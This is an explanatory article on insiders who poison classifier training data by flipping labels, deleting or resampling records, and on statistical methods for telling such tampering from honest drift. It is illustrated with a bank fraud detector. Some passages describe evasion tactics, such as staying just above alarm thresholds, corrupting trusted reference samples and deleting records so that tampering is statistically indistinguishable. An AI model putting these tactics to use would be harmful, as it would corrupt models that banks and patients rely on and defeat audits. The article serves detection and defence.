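# Insider manipulation of class proportions and labels in training data, and how to tell it from honest data drift

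## Class composition, honest drift and what an insider can change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate for card payments or healthy and diseased for chest X-rays. It learns from training data, a collection of past records that each pair a description of a case with a label, the class that a person or system assigned to it. The dataset's class composition is the number of records in each class and which records carry which label. Along with the descriptions, it shapes what the classifier learns. A classifier trained on very few frauds will tend to classify a doubtful payment as legitimate, and one trained on frauds labeled "legitimate" will learn to classify similar payments as legitimate too.

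Class composition changes constantly for innocent reasons. Crime may fall, a hospital may start serving a different district, or a company may rewrite its labelling rules. Honest drift is any change in the data that nobody made in order to harm the model, including changes to collection and labelling rules.

People can also change the composition on purpose. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns, and it can leave the descriptions untouched. In label flipping, the attacker gives existing records a wrong label. In selective sampling, the attacker leaves every label correct and chooses which records to keep, add, duplicate or remove. Both are easy for an insider, meaning a person, contractor or software agent with legitimate access to the data or to the pipeline that prepares them. Counting labels shows that the composition has changed, but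 finding out why is much harder and often impossible from the data alone.

### Two ways to split the data

Write x for the description of a record and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the frequency of each combination of description and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(y) is the class share, the proportion of records that belong to a class. Textbooks call it the class prior. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) describes what the records of one class look like. The factor p(x) is the mix of inputs regardless of label, and p(y|x) is the chance that a record with description x belongs to class y.

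Label shift is a change in the class proportions, p(y), while the distribution of features within each class, p(x|y), stays fixed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Medical researchers also use the terms prevalence shift and prior probability shift, which *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats as interchangeable with label shift. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift suited to problems where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Card fraud arguably fits, since the fraud causes the pattern of purchases.

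Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone, with p(y|x) fixed, but it can still change the class share. For example, if 1% of shop payments and 5% of online payments are fraudulent, and a quarter of payments happen online, the fraud share is 2%. If the online portion halves to 12.5%, the fraud share drops to 1.5%, although the fraud rate for each kind of payment is unchanged. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating class shares, separates covariate shift that changes those shares from covariate shift that does not.

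Concept drift is a change in which label is right for a given input. Concept drift and label shift both change p(y|x), so they are easy to confuse. Lipton and colleagues point out that the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially during an epidemic, even though the definition of pneumonia hasn't changed.

The literature uses drift terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution over time. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes the same usage among data-stream researchers and also gives stricter definitions. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in p(x) and "pure covariate drift" for a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. Even with these definitions, classifying a real case takes judgement.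 *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because an old model that rates borrowers by income slowly fails. But if the same income no longer signals the same creditworthiness, p(y|x) has changed as well.

### One dataset, three causes

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on 100,000 card payments, of which 2,000, or 2%, are fraudulent. Fraud is the minority class, meaning it makes up a small share of the records. In the next batch, that share falls to about 1.5%. The drop could have three quite different causes.

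In the honest history, fraud has declined, and the next 100,000 payments contain 1,500 frauds. In the other two, the next 100,000 payments still contain 2,000 frauds, but an insider makes the fraud rate in the data look like the same 1.5%. In one, the insider changes the label on 500 frauds to "legitimate". In the other, the insider deletes about 508 fraud records. Deletion takes slightly more than 500 because it also shrinks the total, and solving (2,000 − d) / (100,000 − d) = 0.015 gives d ≈ 508.

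| What happened | Labelled fraud | Labelled legitimate | Total | Fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier batch | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2.00% |
| Fraud declines | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 | 1.50% |
| Insider relabels 500 frauds | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 | 1.50% |
| Insider deletes 508 frauds | 1,492 | 98,000 | 99,492 | 1.50% |

In a batch of this size, the fraud count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 44. A fall of 500 is therefore far too large to be noise, while the difference between 1,500 and 1,492 is well within it. Only someone who knew exactly how many payments to expect could notice the 508 missing records, and an insider could replace them with ordinary payments.

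The honest decline in fraud is label shift if the remaining thieves work as thieves did before, because p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Deleting frauds at random has the same effect. Relabelling neither adds nor removes payments, so p(x) stays exactly the same while p(y|x) changes, as in concept drift.

Suppose that one pattern, say several purchases within a minute, occurs in 10% of frauds and 0.1% of legitimate payments. In the earlier batch, 200 frauds and 98 legitimate payments have the pattern, so 67% of the payments with it are fraud. The counts become 150 and about 98 after the honest decline, and about 149 and 98 after random deletion, so the share falls to 60% in both cases. After random relabelling, 150 payments with the pattern carry the fraud label and 148 do not, so the share is 50%. This lower share distinguishes relabelling from deletion, but it is not evidence of malice,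 because honest reviewers who had begun to write off a quarter of these cases as customer error would produce the same 50%. An insider who picks records with care, instead of at random, will also change p(x|y), and then each cause no longer corresponds to a single factor.

### When the classes themselves change

A fourth kind of change alters the list of classes or what they mean. An organisation may merge two classes, split one, or change the boundary between them. For example, some bank customers dispute purchases they actually made. If 500 of the 2,000 frauds are such disputes and the bank stops counting them as fraud, the new totals are 1,500 fraud and 98,500 non-fraud records, the same as in the relabelling row of the table. If the insider had relabelled the same 500 records, the two datasets would be identical. Splitting a class can also look like a drop to anyone who monitors only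 one class. If the bank splits "fraud" into 1,500 cases of stolen cards and 500 of account takeover, the stolen-card class makes up 1.5% of the data, whereas fraud made up 2%.

In medicine, data can drift honestly when the correct label for the same image changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the data the system learned from. No method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, so the model has to be retrained on new labelled examples. Whoever supplies those examples has considerable influence over what the model learns.

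An insider can also disguise poisoning as a change in class definitions. Someone who helps write the labelling guide can add a rule that moves a chosen set of frauds into the legitimate class. Honest annotators will then apply the rule, and their labels will agree with the guide. Whether the rule was a sensible revision or an attack depends on why its author wrote it, which the dataset doesn't record.

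### Where an insider can reach the data

Class composition is set over several steps, and at each step some people have permission to change things. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) studied a system that identifies vehicles by sound and assumed an attacker with write access to any pipeline stage that lacks a cryptographic signature, such as a malicious insider or a compromised annotation vendor. Dahme rates exposure to label flipping as high for the annotation files, the manifest of processed records, and the files that divide records into training and test sets. The rating is low for the raw recordings and the code that turns them into spectrograms. These ratings are Dahme's judgement, as the experiments only changed labels and stamped a patch on some spectrograms, and did not test every stage.

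For the bank, four places matter.

The first stage is annotation, when analysts review disputed payments and decide which were fraud. An analyst can mark real frauds as customer mistakes, one at a time, with a plausible note on each. Once the labels are in a file, anyone with write access can change 500 of them with a short script, without involving the analysts.

An insider can change class proportions less noticeably through filtering and resampling code. For example, a rule might remove near-duplicates, defined as payments from one card within a few minutes. Thieves often use a stolen card in bursts, so the rule would remove a larger share of fraud than of legitimate payments, yet every line of the code would have a plausible innocent explanation. Resampling is even easier to manipulate. Teams often duplicate minority-class records or remove some of the majority so that the model sees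 enough of the rare class. Lipton and colleagues observe that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes, although the true shares are rarely equal. When a team chooses the training share rather than measuring it, an insider can change it by editing one number in a settings file.

Finally, an insider can change the split between training and test data, which determines how the model's success is measured. If the relabelled frauds are spread across both sets, the test will count the errors the insider wanted as correct. In the bank's case, a useless model that classifies every payment as legitimate scores 98% accuracy on the true labels and 98.5% after the relabelling.

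### What an outsider lacks

Most poisoning research is about a different attacker, one who can submit data and hope that the victim trains on it. To lower the bank's fraud share from 2% to 1.5%, that attacker would have to add 33,333 legitimate payments, so that the 2,000 frauds made up only 1.5% of the total, while the insider could do it with 500 edits.

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) fairly objects that in most threat models the attacker can inject or modify training data, while in practice developers of language models guard this data closely and can keep outsiders away with access controls and encryption. The objection is much weaker for insiders, because they have authorised access.

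An insider's authority gives them access to the data and also makes a harmful edit harder to notice. Correcting labels, removing duplicates and rebalancing classes are ordinary duties in data work, so the harmful edit appears in the log among hundreds of harmless ones by the same person.

The insider also tends to know which checks are in place. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know everything about a classifier, but find it less plausible that the attacker also has full knowledge of a detector that runs alongside it. That is reasonable for an outsider, but a member of the team may have written the detector, or may know that it raises an alarm when the fraud share drops below 1.4% and stop reducing the share at 1.5%.

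An insider's most damaging advantage is probably control over the data that defenders use for checking. Many defences compare suspect records with a trusted reference sample, a set of records whose labels and selection are known to be untouched by the suspected insider. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on such a sample after putting bad records into it. One detector of poisoned images caught 99.95% of the poison when its sample was 100 clean images, but 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misclassify any input containing them) let 12.58% of attacks through with a clean sample and 81.82% with eight bad records in 1,000.

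The results are more mixed than the summary by Zeng and colleagues, repeated by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, that the defences collapse at under 1% contamination. Contamination ranged from 0.8% to 20% across the five defences, and the one most relevant here, a training method that resists wrong labels, held up best. On a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped at random, its accuracy fell from 91.18% to 81.84% when 20 of its 100 reference records had wrong labels, which was still higher than the 69.99% of a model with no defence. An insider who controls the reference data can do serious harm, but how much depends heavily on the method.

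Han and colleagues sort defences by what the defender trusts, and few options remain when the suspect is an insider. Some defences rely on the labels of the whole training set, which does not help once somebody has manipulated those labels. Others rely on a verified set, which the insider may have helped to assemble. Defences that use no trusted data search for statistical outliers, but they are less precise. Han and colleagues also found that the spread of verified clean records across classes mattered more than their number, so an insider has reason to manipulate the class composition of the reference sample.

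Human inspection helps more here than against most attacks studied in poisoning research. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good, though not perfect, at spotting pictures with altered labels, but close to chance at spotting those with subtly altered pixels. A frog labelled "truck" is obviously wrong, but a fraudulent payment labelled "legitimate" often looks like any other payment, and if the insider deletes records, there is nothing to inspect.

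### Threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) presents the one that deals most directly with class shares, in a framework first published in a journal in 2014. The designer specifies the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the classifier's feedback. For capability, the designer specifies whether the attack affects training data or only the inputs at the time of use, whether and how far it changes the class priors, how many records of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) considers the effect on priors separately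 for training and test data, which suits an insider who controls the split between them.

The framework comes with a model of the data. It begins from p(y)p(x|y) and adds a flag A to every record, true if the attacker manipulated the record and false if not. Records with a false flag look the way their class normally looks. The three histories of the bank's data translate as follows:

- Relabelling lowers the fraud prior to 1.5% and raises the flag on 500 of the 98,500 "legitimate" records, about 0.5% of them, whose descriptions follow the fraud distribution.
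- Random deletion lowers the fraud prior to 1.5% and raises no flag at all.
- An honest decline also lowers the prior and raises no flag. Biggio and colleagues allow for it by letting the distribution of untouched records vary with time.

This notation represents deletion and honest decline in the same way. It fits selective deletion less well. If the insider removes only the frauds from one kind of shop, the remaining frauds are genuine and unaltered, but as a group they no longer look like normal fraud. This violates the model's assumption that fraud records whose flag is false look like normal fraud.

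Biggio and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker changes the priors. They used a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like, and the attacker feeds it malicious packets during training. They raised the malicious share of the training data from zero to one half and stopped there because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data. With one setting of the detector, performance dropped suddenly as the share rose, and at about 1% it was already worse than with the alternative setting, which barely suffered until the share passed 30%. The limit of one half is reasonable for an outsider but doesn't apply to an employee whose filtering code processes every record, who is constrained instead by the risk that a colleague will notice.

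Miller and colleagues make a distinction that is important for detection, between training sets that start clean and those that may not. In some studies, the training set starts clean and is later altered by further data collection, continuous learning from incoming data, or what they call an "adversarial insider". The defender can then train the model with and without the later data and check whether that data reduces accuracy on a clean validation set. In what they call the embedded scenario, the defender cannot assume a clean start and has no time stamps or provenance record (a log of where each record came from and who changed it, when and how) to identify any part of the data as safe.

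An insider may be able to defeat the comparison in the first of these settings, which needs validation data that the insider has not touched and suspect data to leave out. Miller and colleagues note that poison can enter the validation and test sets too. A defender can withhold suspicious additions and train again, but can test for a deletion only if they kept an old copy of the data.

The taxonomy that organisations are now most likely to consult is the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not classify them by whether the attacker is inside or outside the organisation, so readers have to describe an insider by combining the six capabilities it lists: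 control of training data, of the model, of testing data, of labels and of source code, and the ability to query the model. The bank's insider has several of these at once. The insider also controls the held-out test set that a team uses to judge a model before release, but this has no clear place in the taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues use "testing data control" for tampering with inputs after deployment.

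Most of the frameworks here also leave out deletion. Vassilev and colleagues define control of training data as inserting or modifying records. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the survey that inspired the NIST treatment of poisoning, defines the poisoned dataset as the clean records plus a set of poisoning records, so the dataset can only grow. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into those that modify labels, those that modify inputs, and those that modify both or invent whole records. An insider who keeps some correct records and drops others does none of these things. Only the framework of Biggio and colleagues has a natural place for selective sampling, in its question about class priors.

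The standard attacker model also skews what researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the labels can effectively make a model fail on chosen cases by flipping them, and that researchers have therefore mostly studied targeted attacks in which the attacker cannot change the labels. This focus makes scientific sense because the harder problem is more interesting, but it sets aside the insider's case, in which the attacker does control the labels.

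### What the attacker wants

Insiders may change class composition for several purposes, which differ in how much data they require and how noticeable the changes are.

The crudest attack does general damage, and the security literature calls it an availability attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) associates it with random label flipping, which lowers accuracy on all classes. Vassilev and colleagues note that it may require poisoning a large percentage of records and that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. An insider who wants to avoid being caught has little reason to choose it unless the goal is to discredit the system.

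Failure on one class is harder to notice. Cinà and colleagues would call the bank's case error-specific, because the insider wants the model to label frauds as one particular class, "legitimate". The usual measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of targeted test cases that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of a dataset of about 9,600, and the resulting model classified 95.7% of unseen trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test cases and the damage stays within that class, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than β, and trucks were under 3% of the data. Checking accuracy class by class exposes the attack, as long as the test labels are correct.

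The bank's numbers resemble Dahme's, with 0.5% of all records and about a quarter of the minority class relabelled, but this is not enough to predict the same collapse. Dahme had only about 182 trucks in the training set and concedes that this partly explains the result, whereas the bank would still have 1,500 correctly labelled frauds to learn from. Some of Dahme's figures are also inconsistent. The heaviest attack in the paper relabels 192 trucks, more than the training set is supposed to contain.

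An insider may also target a group of people instead of a class. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker picks records that share certain features, such as customers from one district, and flips their labels. The number of poisoned records needed grows with the size of the group. Researchers have staged both sampling and labelling attacks of this kind against classifiers designed to treat groups equally. These attacks may leave the class proportions unchanged. If the insider relabels 500 frauds from one district as legitimate and 500 legitimate payments from another as fraud, the totals remain 2,000 and 98,000, and a monitor that counts classes will detect no change.

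Finally, an insider may target the decision to retrain. Many organisations monitor incoming data for drift and update the model when the data seem to have changed, and data-stream researchers have begun to classify the ways an adversary can exploit this. Vassilev and colleagues give an industrial example in which operators often retrain a plant's attack detectors to keep up with gradual changes in its signals, so an attacker can pass off signals from corrupted sensors as part of the change. At the bank, an insider could relabel enough frauds to set off the drift alarm, so that the model is retrained on the altered batch. The insider could block an update just as easily. If fraud really has fallen to 1,500 cases in 100,000, duplicating about 510 fraud records brings the share back to 2%, and the old model stays in service.

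## Theory: what the data alone can and cannot reveal

An investigator who sees the bank's fraud share fall from 2% to 1.5% needs to determine whether the class composition really changed, and why. If payments are independent of each other, the fall of 500 frauds is about 11 times the standard deviation of 44. Allowing for chance variation in both the old and new batches reduces this to about 8.5 standard deviations, which still leaves no real doubt that the composition changed.

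Small changes can still go undetected. An insider who removes 80 frauds changes the count by less than two standard deviations, and real counts probably vary more than this calculation assumes because thieves often use stolen cards in bursts. Larger batches make small changes in the fraud share easier to detect, since chance moves it by about 0.014 percentage points in a million payments, compared with 0.044 in 100,000. But in some cases, no amount of data can reveal what caused a change.

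### When two causes produce the same data

Suppose an insider deletes each fraud record with probability 0.254 and keeps everything else. As in the earlier example, this removes about 508 frauds and lowers the fraud share to 1.5%, while p(x|y) stays the same. The remaining records follow the distribution q(y)p(x|y), with q(fraud) = 1.5%. If fraud had really fallen to 1.5% and thieves had kept using the same methods, the records would follow the same distribution. Any statistic an investigator could compute from the records, from a simple count to the output of a neural network, therefore has the same distribution in both cases.

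Researchers depend on this equivalence when they simulate honest change. To imitate label shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues deleted a fraction of the fives from their training and validation data, as an insider would. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, divided images and product reviews into two datasets, selecting at random within each class but in different proportions from class to class. Their test for a change in p(x|y) found none, as they expected. Conversely, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, model an adversary who chooses the class shares while p(x|y) stays fixed.

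How well an investigator can do depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions that the two causes produce. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that honest change (H) and tampering (T) are equally likely, and that the investigator alleges tampering whenever the data fall in some set A. The chance of a mistake is

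½ H(A) + ½ (1 − T(A)) = ½ − ½ (T(A) − H(A))

The best choice of A maximizes T(A) − H(A), and the maximum value is the TV. The lowest achievable error is therefore (1 − TV)/2. If the two causes never produce the same data, TV is 1 and the investigator can always be right. For random deletion and honest label shift, TV is 0, and the best method does no better than a coin toss, however many records the bank has. If tampering is rarer than honest change, an investigator can be right more than half the time by always assuming honesty, but will then miss every attack.

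An insider takes a greater risk if the choice of which frauds to delete depends even slightly on their descriptions. TV is then above zero, and evidence accumulates with each record, though sometimes slowly. Wang and colleagues prove that the TV between two distributions over n records is at most n times the TV for a single record. If the TV per record is 0.0001, an investigator needs at least 5,000 records before any test could raise the alarm 50 percentage points more often under one cause than under the other.

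Wang and colleagues also show that an attacker who knows two distributions can make a sample from one statistically identical to a sample from the other by replacing, on average, a fraction of the records equal to the TV between the distributions. With p(x|y) fixed, the TV between 2% and 1.5% fraud is 0.005, so the bank's insider needs to replace about 500 of 100,000 records. The theorem also covers changes other than class shares, so an insider with enough access can imitate any honest change that colleagues would find believable.

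Proofs that poison is detectable do not conflict with this, because they concern other attacks. *ASSET* (2023), a method for finding records with hidden triggers, assumes that poisoned and clean records never coincide. TV is then 1 and a perfect detector exists, as long as the poisoned records do not occur naturally. After a deletion, every remaining record is natural, so this guarantee does not apply. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) develops a test that uses some clean data, but acknowledges that someone might craft a dataset in which every item looks normal and only the order and frequency are wrong.

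Only evidence from outside the records, such as an old copy of the data, can distinguish random deletion of fraud records from a real decline in fraud. If the deletion was selective, comparing the remaining fraud records with trusted older ones could reveal it. But a difference could also mean that thieves changed their methods, and an insider can choose deletions that keep the sample close to the original, an attack known as stealthily biased sampling.

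### Estimating class shares without the labels

Relabelling is more promising for the investigator, because the altered records are still in the dataset and their descriptions are evidence about how much fraud there really is. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced to correct for honest label shift, estimates the class shares of a new batch from its descriptions alone.

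Write p for the older, trusted data, q for the new batch, and ŷ for the class that a fixed classifier predicts. The prediction depends only on the description x. If each class still looks the same, the classifier must make the same errors on each class as before, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Adding up over the true classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The investigator can count the left side, which is the share of new payments that the classifier assigns to each class. The error rates p(ŷ|y) come from the trusted data and form the confusion matrix C, with one column for each true class. Only the new class shares q(y) are unknown, and there are as many equations as classes. Inverting the matrix solves them: q(y) = C⁻¹ q(ŷ). With two classes, this reduces to

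q(fraud) = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The derivation assumes that the change is label shift, meaning p(x|y) stays fixed, and that every class in the new batch also occurs in the trusted data. It also assumes that the matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the classifier flags frauds and legitimate payments at different rates. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, since the equation corrects for its errors.

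The classifier's accuracy does affect the precision of the estimates. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) by a quantity that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records and contains the factor 1/σ². σ measures how far the confusion matrix, with its entries weighted by class share, is from being impossible to invert. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the smallest class share, so the factor is at least 4 for two equal classes and at least 2,500 when fraud makes up 2% of payments. Rare classes are therefore hard to estimate however good the classifier is, and they are also where an insider can have the most effect with the fewest edits.

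### A gap between the features and the labels

The bank's new batch has labels, so an investigator can compare the share of fraud in those labels with the share BBSE estimates from the features. Lipton and colleagues designed BBSE for batches without labels and did not test it on tampering, so its use here is an inference from their equation.

Suppose the bank has a trusted classifier that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If the true fraud share is still 2%, it flags 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78% of payments. If the true share has fallen to 1.5%, it flags about 2.34%. In a batch of 100,000, the difference is 445 payments, or roughly nine standard deviations.

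| What happened | Share labelled fraud | Share flagged | Share implied by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud declines | 1.50% | 2.34% | 1.50% |
| Insider deletes 508 frauds at random | 1.50% | 2.34% | 1.50% |
| Insider relabels 500 frauds at random | 1.50% | 2.78% | 2.00% |
| Bank stops counting 500 disputed purchases as fraud | 1.50% | 2.78% | 2.00% |

A gap between the last two columns points to relabelling, but it does not show who relabelled the payments or whether they were right to. If the disputed purchases look like other frauds to the classifier, an honest change of labelling rules produces the same half-point gap as an attack.

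Deletion leaves no gap between the recorded and implied fraud shares, because deleting a record also removes its features. This is still roughly true when the insider deletes selectively. If the classifier would have caught all 508 deleted frauds, the implied share would be 1.44%, which differs from the recorded 1.50% by about one standard error.

The calculation is also sensitive to the false positive rate. After the relabelling, the 98,500 payments labelled legitimate include 980 false alarms and 450 real frauds that the classifier catches, so it flags 1.45% of them. An honest decline in fraud would give the same counts if the false positive rate had risen from 1% to 1.45%, perhaps because ordinary customers had started to shop in ways that resemble fraud. The investigator can partly check for this with a test that Lipton and colleagues suggest, which reweights the old records to match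 the estimated class shares and checks whether their features then match the new batch. After relabelling they should match, since nobody changed the features. New shopping habits would probably make them differ.

The implied share also has sampling error. If the investigator measured the error rates on 10,000 trusted payments, of which 200 were frauds, the standard error of the implied share is about 0.13 percentage points, mostly because the false positive rate is uncertain. A gap of 0.5 points is still convincing, but if the insider had relabelled only 200 frauds, the gap would be 0.2 points, which is too small to be convincing.

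This check needs error rates measured on labels that the insider could not reach. An investigator who measured them on the tampered batch would find a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1.45%. With 2.78% of the batch flagged, the formula would then give an implied share of 1.50%, which exactly matches the share in the altered labels. This match is guaranteed, because the formula only rearranges the counts from that same batch.

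Retraining can also hide the gap. Suppose the bank trains a new model on the altered labels and the model catches only 70% of frauds. It flags 2.38% of payments, and an investigator who still assumes a 90% catch rate will compute a fraud share of 1.55%. Measuring the new model's error rates on trusted labels corrects this. BBSE can use even a model trained on bad data if its errors are known, though a poor model gives a less precise answer. Lipton and colleagues note that an organisation may already have a deployed predictor trained on older data, and a model from before the suspected insider arrived would work well here.

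### Testing each part of the distribution

The closest published test is DetectShift, which Maia Polo and colleagues built to show practitioners what kind of change their data have undergone. They did not try it on tampering. It requires labelled records from both periods and measures change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The total divergence splits in two ways:

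KL(x,y) = KL(y|x) + KL(x) = KL(x|y) + KL(y)

If fraud really declines, KL(x|y) is zero and the whole change lies in KL(y). Random relabelling leaves KL(x) at zero, so the change is all in KL(y|x), which *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) calls concept shift. DetectShift should therefore be able to distinguish relabelling from a real decline in fraud. Unlike the gap calculation, it uses the full description of each payment instead of a single flag.

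Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the divergences by pooling the two datasets and training a classifier to predict which one each record came from. To test whether p(x|y) changed, they repeatedly shuffle the dataset tags among records of the same class and check whether the real divergence is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. To test whether p(y|x) changed, they replace the labels with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x). The false alarm rate is guaranteed for the first test, but for the second it depends on how good the estimate is. This makes the second test less reliable for detecting relabelling, which changes p(y|x).

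Their study of Brazilian credit records shows that such a test can locate a change without identifying its cause. The data covered a million consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, and the label recorded whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. From February 2020, more of the total change came from the labels and their relation to the features. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that this happened because banks had granted longer payment intervals and lower interest rates during the pandemic. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from knowledge of events in Brazil, not from the data. An insider who relabelled records would change the same part of the distribution.

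### How accurate current estimators are

Recent methods improve on the confusion-matrix method but have a drawback for investigations. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compares a refined version of BBSE with two methods that use the classifier's probabilities as well as its predicted classes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) adjusts each record's probabilities to the current guess of the class shares, averages them to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The paper's own method, LEIP, starts with the most confident predictions and updates the shares one record at a time.

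The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with new class shares drawn at random. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated class ratios, in thousandths, for the most severe shifts and 1,000 validation images. Calibration here means adjusting the probabilities so that, for instance, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

| Method | Uncalibrated | After calibration by vector scaling |
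|---|---|---|
| Refined BBSE | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| EM | 19.6 | 2.8 |
| LEIP | 17.7 | 2.3 |

EM and LEIP perform much better with calibration than without it. Calibration needs labelled validation data, so an investigator who adopts these more accurate methods depends even more on labels the insider has not touched. The figures are also unlikely to carry over to fraud, because CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) points out that existing techniques rarely account for imbalanced training data.

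Zhang, Batista and Kanhere also found that adjusting a classifier to the estimated class shares does not reliably improve it. Under severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell significantly because the adjusted classifier missed more examples of the rare classes. If the bank's team mistook relabelling for a real decline in fraud and adjusted for it, the classifier would become less likely to flag fraud, which would help the insider.

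*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a test for confirming such an adjustment without fixing the sample size in advance, and still recommends BBSE for estimating the shift. Confirmation means that the data fit the adjusted class shares, but data from which an insider had randomly deleted fraud cases would fit them just as well.

### Recovering flip rates from the labels themselves

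If the bank has no trusted sample at all, an investigator might still hope to work out from the altered dataset how many labels somebody flipped. The theory of label noise sets out when this is possible. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, describe each labelled class as a mixture of the two true classes, a set-up now known as the mutual contamination model. With P₀ for legitimate payments, P₁ for frauds, and a tilde for what the labels show:

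P̃₀ = (1 − π₀) P₀ + π₀ P₁

P̃₁ = (1 − π₁) P₁ + π₁ P₀

Here π₀ is the proportion of payments labelled legitimate that are really frauds. At the bank it is 500 out of 98,500, or about 0.5%, and π₁ is zero. These contamination rates differ from flip rates, which are the proportion of each true class that was mislabelled. The insider flipped 500 of 2,000 frauds, so the flip rate for fraud is 25%.

An investigator cannot determine the contamination rates from the labelled data alone. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a solution with no label noise always fits, because the investigator can take both labelled classes at face value and conclude that some legitimate payments look like fraud. They prove that the solution is unique under two conditions. The contamination rates must add up to less than 1, since otherwise swapping the names of the classes would fit equally well. The true classes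 must also be mutually irreducible, meaning neither can be written as a mixture that includes the other.

In practice, researchers often assume a stronger version of the second condition, that each class has anchor points, which are descriptions that belong to that class with certainty. Suppose some kinds of payment are always fraudulent. After the insider's random relabelling, 75% of them carry the fraud label, so the investigator infers a flip rate of 25%. The 1,500 labelled frauds must then be three quarters of the true total of 2,000.

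But the assumption fails for the burst pattern from the earlier example, several purchases within a minute. In the untouched data, only 67% of payments with this pattern were fraud, so an investigator who took the pattern as a sure sign of fraud would infer a flip rate of 33% when nobody had flipped anything. After the relabelling, 50% of these payments are labelled fraud, and the same investigator would infer a flip rate of 50%, twice the real one. An investigator with trusted older labels could compare 50% with 67% and get the right answer, 25%, provided that the pattern was still as good a sign of fraud as before.

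Blanchard and colleagues show that their unique solution is also the one with the most noise consistent with the data. For the bank, with true anchor points, the same data fit any number of flipped frauds from 0 to 500. Blanchard and colleagues justify choosing the maximum by proving that only this rule meets four reasonable mathematical requirements, such as giving stable answers when noise increases slightly. That is a good reason to use it as a general procedure, but it isn't evidence of what happened at a particular bank. An investigator should treat the result as an upper limit on the noise.

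The estimates are also rough compared with the share of labels an insider might flip. When Blanchard and colleagues added known amounts of noise to two datasets, with 1,000 or 2,000 records per class, their better method's estimates of the contamination were off by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The bank's contamination is only 0.5%, although the bank has far more records. In a third test, on particles from a nuclear source, nobody knew the true rates, so the researchers used physics to judge whether the estimates were sensible.

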